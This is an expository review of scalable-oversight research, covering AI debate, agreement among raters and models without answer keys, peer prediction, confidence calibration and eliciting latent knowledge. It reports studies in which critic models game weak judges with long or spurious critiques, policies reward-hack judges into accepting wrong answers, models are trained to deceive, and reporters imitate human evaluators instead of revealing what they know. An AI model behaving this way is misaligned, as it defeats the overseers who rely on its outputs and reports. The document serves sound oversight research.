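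Irving and colleagues proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited time can correctly decide any problem in PSPACE. A judge who only reads one model's argument can decide only problems whose answers have short proofs. A single prover who answers the judge's questions can also cover all of PSPACE, but that result, unlike the one for debate, breaks down when some steps are questions to an oracle. The difference matters because many real questions depend on human judgement.

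The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge is right about the final step. Chen and colleagues add that debate requires two models of equal ability with a real incentive to oppose each other, one of which argues for the truth. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would produce this, because they expected lying to be harder than refuting a lie. In their small experiment, a classifier given six random pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59.4 percent of the time. When two opposing programs chose the pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent.

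### Flaws that nobody can find

In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the obfuscated arguments problem, a way for a dishonest debater to win. The dishonest debater breaks a claim into parts so that one part must be false, but neither debater can tell which.

Their example uses a 600-digit number that is the product of two secret 300-digit primes. A fast test shows that the number isn't prime, but no known method could find its factors in a reasonable time. A claims that the number is prime. To defend this, A divides the numbers that could be its smallest factor into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. B knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which. If B guesses, A divides that range into ten smaller ones. B's chance of guessing right at every step is about one in 10^300.

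The judge sees B challenge step after step without exposing an error, and would see the same if A were telling the truth. The judge can't accept B's word that a flaw exists somewhere, because a dishonest critic could say the same about any correct argument. In this example the judge could run the fast test, but most questions have no such test. Brown-Cohen and colleagues report that arguments of this kind arose in Barnes's experiments without anyone planting them.

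### Estimating where the flaw might be

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that B no longer has to find the flaw. In their prover-estimator debate, A (the prover) still breaks the claim into parts, and B (the estimator) gives a probability that each part is true. A then picks a part and labels B's probability for it too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. A gains points when B's next estimates show an error in that direction. In the last round, the judge's verdict replaces B's estimate.

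In the prime example, B can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and that each is equally likely to contain it, so each of A's claims has a 90 percent chance of being true. A doesn't know where the factor is either, so whichever range A picks, B's estimate is probably off by only 0.1, and after another split, by about 0.01. A gains almost nothing, and B's estimate that the number isn't prime stands.

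But B can also defeat some true claims by doubting many parts a little. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is stable if, when each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. Suppose two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, and the claim is that most of them do. Reversing the majority means overturning a quarter of the favourable studies, which gives ρ = 4. An argument with ten steps that must all be right has ρ = 10, since ten 5 percent risks can add up to 50 percent.

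Stability also determines how much training the method needs. With five levels of argument, developers would have to run roughly ρ^5 debates before honest answers earned a noticeably higher reward. That is about 1,000 debates for ρ = 4 and 100,000 for ρ = 10.

The proof needs further assumptions:

- The honest prover must know the correct answer to every part, and have at least one stable way to break down the claim. Otherwise the protocol rejects the claim even if it is true.
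- B needs more computing power than A. The proven limit on how much grows eightfold with each extra part per round, so ten parts alone contribute a factor of about a billion.
- Training must reach an equilibrium in which neither model can do much better by changing its strategy.

Mathematical proofs are usually unstable because one wrong step ruins them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof checkers such as Lean for the mathematical parts of an argument. The 2025 version of their paper defined stability incorrectly, and the July 2026 version corrects the main theorem.

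Even with all these assumptions, the theorem guarantees only that a model trained this way will answer nearly all questions from some distribution correctly. The judge may still pick the wrong winner in some debates. Users therefore have more reason to trust the model because of how it was trained than because it won a particular debate. They also need another bridging assumption, that their question resembles those used in training.

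### Experiments with people as judges

In early experiments, reported in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a story that only the debaters could read. Debate raised accuracy from 48 to 76 percent for weaker models acting as judges, and from 60 to 88 percent for human judges. In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind used weaker models as judges on many kinds of tasks, including mathematics and coding. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. Some of the benefit in Khan's experiments therefore probably came from debaters quoting evidence that the judge couldn't otherwise see.

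In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people with mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 judged factual claims about it. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with a debate between two copies of GPT-4o, but fell slightly with a single consultant, which argued for the wrong answer about half the time. Judges who started with the right answer kept it only about half the time when a consultant argued against it.

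The human judges also gave their confidence, so Rahman and colleagues could measure calibration. The judges' Brier score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Always saying "50 percent" would have scored 0.25, so the judges did worse than that after consultancy and only slightly better after debate.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran a larger study with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological topics. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5. In each group, about half of the participants began with a false general belief about their topic. These are the percentages of correct judgements in the two studies:

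| Study | Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | People | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |
| Carro and colleagues | People | 41.3 → 57.6 | 51.3 → 48.8 |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 → 79.0 | 84.4 → 76.6 |
| Carro and colleagues | GPT-5.2 | 84.9 → 90.4 | not tested |

People improved, but 57.6 percent isn't far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, raised the figure to 65.3 percent. People who were more confident after a debate were right more often, but they were still overconfident. Those who were at least 85 percent confident were right 75 percent of the time. A user who trusted an answer as much as such a judge did would still overtrust it.

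Debaters can also win with style. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues had 369 people each judge a debate about who committed the crime in a detective story. In some debates they kept the evidence the same but rewrote one side's arguments to be longer, to contain more jargon or logical fallacies, or to dwell on information introduced early. On average the changes moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulated side, whether that side was right or wrong. The researchers used only manipulations that had swayed at least one of six AI judges, so a typical debater might sway people less, though one trained to win might sway them more.

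### Experiments with models as judges

Model judges gain less from debate than people do. In the study by Carro and colleagues, GPT-5.2 improved significantly, most other models showed no clear change, and the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent. The stronger models already answered at least about 85 percent of questions correctly without a debate, so they had less room to improve.

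*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when debate helps. One model solved coding problems or visual puzzles, a critic model said whether it agreed with the solution, and a weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three of five pairings of models, by 7 to 16 points on a score that gives equal weight to spotting right and wrong solutions. Most of the benefit came from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions, and one critique worked about as well as a longer exchange.

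In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judges checked much less for themselves once they could read a critic's opinion. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but they suggest testing, before relying on a critic, whether it is better than the judge at spotting errors and whether the judge checks what it says.

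The judge's ability seems to matter more as debaters improve. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) found that judges' success on questions about common misconceptions rose with their general ability, while stronger debaters did no better at misleading them. That study assumed the debaters really opposed each other. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models that worked together to resolve their disagreement helped the judge more than debate did in 10 of 12 conditions. Weak judges benefited most from cooperation, and debate did better with stronger judges. But cooperating models may agree on a mistake, and the judge then hears no objection.

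Developers would mainly want debate for training, where a model gets many chances to learn what its judge overlooks. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed about as reliable as before. The model's best accuracy was 74.8 percent with a critic, 72.6 percent without one, and 77.3 percent when a program marked the answers.

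The critic also learned to exploit the judge. When Kenton and colleagues didn't limit the length of its critiques, it wrote longer and longer ones and won almost every time, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of up to 150 words fixed this but left the critic less room to explain real errors. In a similar experiment in 2026, Wells and colleagues also saw the critic learn to win with spurious objections. Both teams could tell what was happening because they had the correct answers. On a task without an answer key, a rising reward could come from better answers or from a critic that has learned to fool the judge.

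### When the last step is itself a matter of judgement

Debate replaces a hard question with an easier one that someone must be able to check. In the invoice example, anyone can read the amount. But if two models debate whether a set of experiments shows that a new AI system is safe, the dispute may narrow to whether one test resembles real use closely enough. Experts may disagree about that, and later events may not settle it. The judge's verdict is then no more reliable than the judge's opinion on that point, and measuring the reliability of that opinion would require known answers to similar questions.

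The judge's general record is also a poor guide, because the debaters influence which step the debate ends on. Suppose an argument has 20 steps, and the judge would be right about 19 of them. If the debate ended on a random step, the judge would be right 95 percent of the time. But a dishonest critic who knows the judge's weakness will challenge the one true step that the judge thinks is false, and win every time. Experts could get a fairer estimate by checking a random sample of the steps on which real debates ended, and checking one narrow step may be much less work than checking a whole answer. The audit doesn't help where the experts share the judge's mistake.

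Trusting a debate's result also requires showing that the honest side could have won. When a critic finds no flaw, the argument may be sound, or it may contain a flaw that the critic couldn't find or couldn't explain to the judge. Researchers can measure how often the honest side wins on questions with known answers, but applying that rate to questions nobody can check assumes that true claims are as easy to defend there. A more capable critic may find more flaws, but if explaining them takes concepts the judge doesn't have, the judge still has to decide whom to believe.

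## Agreement among models or raters without an answer key

Unlike debate, measuring agreement among raters doesn't require a judge. Several raters, which may be people, medical tests or AI models, answer the same questions separately, and a researcher counts how often they agree. Weyuker's remedy of comparing two separately written programs uses the same idea. Trust in a rater would be calibrated if it matched the accuracy that the agreement rates imply.

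### Accuracy from agreement rates

Suppose three raters, A, B and C, answer many yes-or-no questions whose right answers nobody knows. A and B agree on 82 percent of the questions, and C agrees with each of the others on 74 percent. These three rates are enough to work out how accurate each rater is, if the raters err independently and are as accurate when the right answer is "yes" as when it is "no".

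Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong. If A is right with probability a and B with probability b, their agreement rate is

g_AB = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

which rearranges to

2g_AB − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

The quantity 2a − 1 is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for a rater who is always right. Each pair of raters gives an equation of this kind, and combining the three gives

(2a − 1)² = (2g_AB − 1)(2g_AC − 1) / (2g_BC − 1)

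For A, the right-hand side is 0.64 × 0.48 / 0.48 = 0.64, so 2a − 1 is 0.8 and A is right 90 percent of the time. The same holds for B. For C, it is 0.48 × 0.48 / 0.64 = 0.36, so C is right 80 percent of the time.

The square roots could also be negative. The raters would then be right 10, 10 and 20 percent of the time, and they would agree exactly as often. Someone has to know from another source that the raters do better than chance.

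Some years before his test for forecasters, Dawid worked out a more general method for medical records with the statistician Allan Skene, where several observers may note different things about one patient. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimate each observer's error rates when the patient's true response is unknown. Their method allows more than two possible answers and a different error rate for each. In outline, it works like this:

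1. Take the majority answer to each question as a provisional key.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates against that key.
3. Recompute how probable each answer is, giving more weight to the raters who now look more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures stop changing.

The agreement rate between two raters is not enough to determine how accurate each one is. An agreement rate of 82 percent fits two raters who are each right 90 percent of the time, but also one who is always right and one who is right 82 percent of the time. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, get the missing information by giving two tests to two populations with different rates of disease. They compared two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, on 555 people in a school district and 1,322 in a study at a sanatorium. They estimated that the Mantoux missed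 3.4 percent of cases and the Tine 3.1 percent. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux had missed 3.0 percent and the Tine 3.3 percent.

Hui and Walter thought it reasonable to assume independent errors for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. The assumption is weaker in their own example, because both skin tests could miss a person whose skin doesn't react. The close match with the culture results suggests that this did little harm, but checking it required an answer key.

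Later work extended the approach to computer classifiers. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) handles any number of classifiers under the same independence assumption. *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data* (Platanios, Poon and colleagues, 2017) adds logical constraints, such as the rule that one item can't belong to two mutually exclusive categories. On four real data sets, its estimates came within a few percent of the true accuracies.

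### Raters who make the same mistakes

Suppose A and B are two copies of one program, C is independent of them, and each is right 70 percent of the time. The copies agree on every question, and C agrees with them on 58 percent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). The formula then gives the copies an accuracy of 100 percent and C an accuracy of 58 percent, in effect using the copies' answers as the key.

Adding raters can fail to catch this, even though ten raters have 45 agreement rates and only ten accuracies to explain them. Suppose a fourth rater, D, is independent and also right 70 percent of the time. The copies look perfect, and C and D each agree with them on 58 percent of questions, so C and D both look 58 percent accurate. Two independent raters of that accuracy should agree on about 51 percent of questions, but C and D agree on 58 percent, so they seem to be copying each other. No further analysis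 of the answers could correct this, because a world in which the copies are always right and C and D share some errors would produce exactly the same answers.

Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones (2024), in *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models*, found the same thing on a large scale. They simulated four medical tests, two of which tended to miss the same patients, under 504 combinations of settings. The standard statistical checks identified the right pair only 10 to 12 percent of the time and picked the other two tests 50 to 65 percent of the time. The method also typically overestimated the share of cases caught by the dependent tests, by about 9 percentage points.

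*Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out that the correlation between two raters' errors is a separate unknown from their error rates. Three raters therefore give three agreement rates but six unknowns (three error rates and three pairwise error correlations).

Some conclusions hold without the independence assumption, and they all come from disagreement. In the first example, the three raters were split on 35 percent of the questions, and at least one rater was wrong on each of those. Their average accuracy therefore can't exceed 1 − 0.35/3, or about 88 percent, however their errors are related. Agreement doesn't show that the raters are right, because all three could be wrong on every question they agree about. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that a common measure of disagreement within a panel of AI judges is zero when the panel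 is unanimous, whether the judges are right or wrong.

### Agreeing witnesses in philosophy

Philosophers reached the same two conditions, better-than-chance accuracy and independence, by thinking about witnesses. Coherentists, who hold that beliefs can be justified by how well they fit together, often compare beliefs to reports from separate witnesses. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* recounts C. I. Lewis's 1946 argument that agreement can't make reports probable unless each witness has some credibility of their own. Similarly, the formula for three raters fails when they all guess, because each pair then agrees half the time and the calculation divides zero by zero.

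Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, considers an inquirer who has several dubious sources and little to go on except how much their reports agree. In the book *Against Coherence*, Olsson argues that no measure of how well reports fit together guarantees that the more coherent set is more likely to be true, other things being equal, even if each witness does better than chance and the witnesses report independently, given the facts. Some philosophers think this result is narrower than it looks because it depends on the particular kind of independence Olsson assumes.

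For someone comparing AI models, the theorem's conditions matter more than the theorem itself. Today's models easily beat chance on most questions. Researchers can use questions with known answers to measure whether the models err independently.

### How dependent AI errors are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both had answered wrongly. On a leaderboard with 71 models, pairs did so 60 percent of the time on average, against 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another with 349 models, they did so 42 percent of the time, against 13 percent at random. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when their makers and architectures differed.

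Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how much evidence a panel of AI judges provides. Their judges chose the better of two responses. The main panel had ten judges, made by prompting five openly available models in two ways each. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means independent and 1 means that they always err together. The formula for correlated outcomes applies here too:

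10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

The ten judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) gives a lower figure for another panel.

Three of the strongest models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, were right 91 to 93 percent of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. Together, they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Suppose two judges are each right 92 percent of the time and agree on an answer. If their errors were independent, the answer would be right 99 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, it would be right 95 percent of the time, so the second judge's agreement would raise confidence by three percentage points instead of seven.

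Correlations of this size also upset the method for estimating accuracy. Here is what it gives for three raters who are each right 70 percent of the time:

| Correlation between errors | How often two raters agree | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 70% |
| 0.21 | 67% | 79% |
| 0.56 | 82% | 90% |
| 1 | 100% | 100% |

A user who relied on the estimate would overtrust the raters by 9 points if they were as correlated as the ten-judge panel, and by 20 points if they were as correlated as the strongest models.

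More varied raters are less likely to share errors, though they may be less accurate. *Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (2013) suggests looking for near-independence among advisers who have not communicated, or among algorithms with different designs or sources of information. Hossain and colleagues found that strong and weak models shared few errors. Adding five weaker models to a panel of six strong ones raised its effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. But on the same questions, a vote among only the three strongest models was more accurate than the mixed panel's vote (93.3 versus 91.5 percent).

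A majority vote can also be less accurate than a single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority answer was right 84.3 percent of the time, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 90.5 percent. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. Manrique and colleagues conclude that reliability has to come from better models or access to legal sources, not from consensus.

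The vote did beat 11 of the 15 models, though, and finding the best model required an answer key. A user without one might do better to follow the majority than to pick a model at random. Manrique and colleagues also report that for 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model was right, and they take this to mean that the models collectively know the answers. This is weak evidence, because with four options per question, at least one of 15 random guessers would be right 98.7 percent of the time.

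Asking one model repeatedly gives even less independent evidence. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, asked 15 open models 529 questions that call for a rough estimate of a quantity. Combining thirty answers from one model typically reduced the error by 1.7 percent, whereas answers that were unbiased on each question would have reduced it by 74 to 79 percent. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, and averaging does not remove that bias. Three rounds of debate cut the spread of the answers by 93 percent but left the shared error in place. Trusting the answers more because they were closer together would have been a mistake, as would accepting a unanimous safety verdict from models that shared a mistaken assumption.

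However, *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that a consensus of different models can be more accurate than a consensus of repeated answers from one model, to the extent that the models' errors differ. Some of the apparent overlap in errors also comes from faulty questions. Several of the hardest questions on Colombian law referred to a document the models had not received. Fortuna and Bertalanič flagged 5.5 percent of their questions as having possibly wrong answers, but removing these changed the models' shared error by only about 5 percent.

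### A second model's surprise

If disagreement is the more dependable signal, it makes sense to look for it in single answers. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have one model answer a question and a second model read the answer. The second model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability p of coming next. Its surprise at an answer of T tokens is

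exp(−(1/T) Σ log p)

If the second model gives the two tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, its surprise is 10. If it gives both tokens 0.9, its surprise is 1.1. In their example, a Llama model answers with confidence that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A Qwen model gives that year a low probability, which flags the error (the right year is 1941).

On a benchmark of academic questions, this signal scored 0.73 at telling wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance. The answering model's own uncertainty scored 0.59. The second model didn't need to be stronger. Models of similar size from different families worked well on these questions, which suggests that the difference between the models mattered more than their ability. On trivia, the answering model's own uncertainty was sometimes the better guide. The largest models tested had only 8 billion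 parameters.

The method can't detect errors that both models make, and measurements by Kim and colleagues suggest that these make up a larger share of all errors as models improve. A strong model that correctly contradicts a common belief would also surprise a weaker reader.

### Peer prediction

Peer prediction comes from economics, where researchers wanted to pay people for honest reports that nobody could verify. It rewards an answer for how well it helps to predict other people's answers. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. Several models answer the same question, and a weaker model called the expert scores them without judging which answer is right:

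1. Pick one model as the source and another as the target.
2. Have the expert state how probable it finds the target's answer.
3. Show the expert the source's answer and have it state the probability again.
4. Give the source the logarithm of the new probability minus the logarithm of the old one.
5. Repeat for every pair of models and average each model's scores.

Suppose the expert first gives the target's answer a probability of 0.2. If the source's answer and reasoning raise this to 0.6, the source scores log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. If a misleading source lowers it to 0.1, the score is log(0.1/0.2), or about −0.7. The expert also earns a reward for stating its probabilities accurately.

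A source model can help an expert predict a target model's answer even when the two models disagree. A model that solves a tricky problem and explains its solution may help the expert foresee a weaker model's mistake, while the weaker model's answer gives little help in predicting the stronger one's. This is an advantage over reciprocal scoring, where forecasters gain by leaving out what only they know, but it depends on the expert being able to use the better explanation.

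Qiu and colleagues prove that if the models and experts start from the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that no model gains by lying while the others are honest. No other equilibrium gives a higher reward. If their starting beliefs differ, the result still holds approximately when there are many varied participants.

Peer prediction was tested on about 37,000 questions, with the correct answers used only to measure the results. In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then retrained it on peer-prediction scores from an expert model with 135 million. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using direct verdicts from a judge with 7 billion parameters. A second experiment measured how well the scores distinguished models instructed to deceive from honest ones. Direct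 judging did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction improved as the size gap widened, including at gaps of more than 100 times.

This is encouraging for tasks on which the overseer is weaker than the system, but the guarantee has gaps. *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) explains that in the 2005 version of peer prediction, honesty is one equilibrium among many, and uninformative answers can score at least as well. In the version by Qiu and colleagues, no equilibrium scores higher than honesty, but some can score the same. The mirror-image problem remains, because if every model swapped "yes" and "no" and the expert expected it, their answers would predict one another just as well. Qiu and colleagues also say that their theorems don't cover collusion. In the retraining experiment, only one of the four models whose answers supplied the scores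 had instructions to deceive, so its answers stood out. A majority telling the same lie would be a much harder case.

The equilibrium also concerns what models believe, so if they all hold the same misconception, each does best by reporting it. The scores only rank models against one another, so a user learns that one is more informative than another but not how often either is right.

### Specialists who each rule out one answer

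People can also combine partial knowledge without having to agree. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) builds on the fact that a cardiologist may be unable to name a patient's disease but able to rule out heart disease. For each multiple-choice question, the researchers choose one option at random and ask the specialist for that option whether it is correct, and the specialist usually says no.

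Let K be the number of options, and let q be the share of these questions on which the AI system avoided the rejected option. A wrong answer has one chance in K − 1 of being the rejected one, so the system's accuracy is

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

Suppose there are four options and the system chose the rejected one on 5 percent of questions. Then q is 0.95 and the accuracy is 85 percent. Each rejection carries less information than a correct answer would, so an equally precise estimate requires 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many rejections as correct answers, here about 3.4 times. Yin and colleagues tried this on medical and financial benchmarks, and also used the estimates to guide an automatic search for better AI agents.

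This method doesn't require raters to err independently, because its formula relies on choosing the specialist at random. But specialists must be right about their own option. If 2 percent of their rejections are mistaken, a system that is right 85 percent of the time appears to be right 80 percent of the time, and a perfect system appears to be right 94 percent. The method also requires a list of options that includes the answer, which may not exist for a question about a new research result.

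### Closeness to an expert model

Another proposal measures agreement with a better model instead of agreement among equals. *A Statistical Measure of Trust in Generative AI* (Ermilova, Yakupova and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to estimate how far to trust a small model, the student, when verified facts are missing. The method compares the student's answers with those of a much larger expert model. A token in the student's answer counts as correct if it matches the expert's token in the same position. A program then learns to predict from the student's internal state whether its next token will match. After this training, users no longer need the expert.

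Matching by position is strict. If the expert writes "The answer is 12" and the student writes "It is 12", no word matches. The program can still learn useful patterns from many such comparisons. Ermilova and colleagues combine its output with measures such as the student's own probabilities, and report the clearest gains on medical questions and short programs, with mixed results on mathematics. Some of the resulting error detectors also worked outside the domain they had learned from, but not consistently.

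Ermilova and colleagues say they don't treat the expert as an oracle, but the last step of their method trains a classifier on answers marked correct or incorrect. The marks come from running the code for programs, and from an automated comparison with the expert's answers for medical questions. The trust measure can therefore be no better calibrated than those marks, which include the expert's mistakes when an expert model supplies the reference answers.

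The measure suits a company that runs a small model for cost or privacy and can consult a larger one beforehand. It is of little use to someone using the most capable model available, since there is no better model to compare it with. Using a weaker model as the reference would count improvements as errors. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers to mark another's. The marking model overrated weaker models that shared its mistakes and underrated stronger ones, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong.

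## The model's stated confidence and internal states

A model may contain information about how likely its answers are to be right, even when there is no better model to compare it with. Trust in an answer could then be defined as calibrated when it equals the probability the model assigns to that answer being right, provided the model reports this probability honestly.

Let m be the probability that the model works out internally and r the figure it reports. Trust at level r will match the share of right answers if

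r = m and P(correct | m) = m

A model is honest about its confidence if the confidence it states matches its internal estimate, and that estimate is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right. Suppose a model reports 90 percent confidence in each of 100 answers and only 60 are right. It may have misjudged its answers, or it may have had a lower estimate that it didn't report. Developers would have to fix these faults in different ways, but marking the answers wouldn't show which one occurred.

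### How models learn to state confidence

In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested two ways for a model to assess itself. For P(True), they showed the model a question with a proposed answer and measured the probability it gave to the word "true". For P(IK), short for "I know", the model estimated its chance of answering correctly before settling on an answer. Larger models did fairly well, but P(IK) lost calibration on new kinds of tasks. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that asking a chat model to state its confidence as a number can work better than using word probabilities.

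Developers can also train models to write a confidence figure next to each answer. In supervised training, they might ask a question ten times, count seven right answers and teach the model to write "70 percent". In reinforcement learning, a program marks the answer, and the reward is higher the closer the stated figure is to 100 percent for a right answer or 0 percent for a wrong one. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning can only reward figures the model writes, so a model that writes "95 percent" almost every time seldom learns that 40 percent would have scored better. The paper's remedy is supervised training beforehand to change the figures the model tends to write.

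Such training can help a lot. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that, before training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model gave many wrong answers the same high confidence as right ones. Training lowered its confidence in many of these errors, and the average logarithmic penalty fell from 4.99 to 0.50. Always answering "50 percent" would give a penalty of 0.69.

How good the figures are without such training depends on the model and the subject. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) scored several sources of confidence on trivia questions (lower is better):

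| Source of the confidence figure | Olmo-3-7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| The model's stated confidence | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| P(True) | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| A probe | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.10 |

A probe is a small classifier trained on marked answers to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer is correct. On grade-school mathematics, stated confidence scored between 0.02 and 0.05 for all three models, about as well as the probe. One reason may be that models solve most of these problems, so high stated confidence is usually close to their actual accuracy. On trivia, Olmo's stated confidence was hardly better than a random number, so someone who had tested it on mathematics would have been badly misled.

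Evidence on whether calibration carries over to other subjects is mixed. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted a correction to models' worded confidence on one of three question sets. Whichever set was used, the correction on average reduced a measure of calibration error on all three. But *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that instruction tuning made models overconfident in languages with little available text, although the tuning included none of those languages and performance in them didn't improve. A position paper, *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), suggests one reason is that models have learned how people express confidence, which is different from learning how often they themselves are right.

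All of these methods depend on graded answers, and the grades may be wrong. Suppose a model has correctly worked out a surprising result in chemistry that nine in ten reviewers would reject. If reviewers grade the answer and the model is rewarded by Brier score, it gets the best expected score by stating 10 percent confidence. This trains the model to state the probability that a reviewer would agree, which matches the probability of being right only where reviewers are reliable.

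### A diamond guarded by cameras

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) built a research problem around this difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. They imagine an AI system that runs a vault to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, uses a plan of action and the video so far from a camera in the vault to predict what the camera will show next. People judge how good each predicted video looks, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best.

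Some plans are too complicated for people to follow. One might protect the diamond, while another lets a thief take it and leaves a picture of it in front of the lens. Both produce the same video. To predict the second video correctly, the predictor must have worked out that the picture would be there, so it contains that information. Latent knowledge is what a model has worked out but people can't see.

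The developers therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on situations simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. At least two quite different reporters would answer perfectly in this training. A direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A human simulator works out what a person who watched the video would conclude and gives that as its answer.

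| Situation | Direct translator | Human simulator | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe and the camera works | "Yes" | "Yes" | Yes |
| A clumsy thief takes it in full view | "No" | "No" | Yes |
| A thief takes it behind a perfect fake image | "No" | "Yes" | No, they would label it "yes" |

Collecting more human labels doesn't help, because both reporters give the same answers wherever people label correctly. If people mislabel 5 of 1,000 videos in a predictable way, the human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 995, so training favours the wrong reporter.

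*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls an answer honest if the model considers it the most probable one. The paper proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes during training that a model can learn to predict, every model that performs optimally on the training objective will imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a method that judges models only by their behaviour may still produce an imitator, however much correct feedback it uses.

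The theorem shows that training may produce an imitator, but not how often. The experiments in which strong models outperformed the labels of weak ones suggest that it doesn't always do so. But a user can't tell whether a particular reporter is honest from its record on marked questions.

### Proposed ways out

Christiano and colleagues tested each idea by looking for any plausible situation in which training could still produce a human simulator. They began with ideas for getting better labels.

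A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the video correctly because they know what happened. A reporter that imitated an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong, but one that imitated an ideally careful observer, who checks for every trick a human could think of, would get them right. This second reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics no human understands.

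People could learn more physics with the help of AI assistants, perhaps trained through debate. But training an assistant to explain everything the predictor has learned may take far more computation than training the predictor. For example, a system that predicts how proteins fold may need much less computation than one that can also explain why. A more speculative idea is to search for the model of the world that would let people predict the videos best, and have people adopt it. That model might have no part that corresponds to "diamond", so people could predict every video and still not know how to answer the question.

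Since labels didn't settle the matter, Christiano and colleagues looked for penalties that would make training prefer the direct translator:

- Penalise complexity. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But if the predictor is very large and works in unfamiliar terms, the dictionary could become longer than the model of human reasoning.
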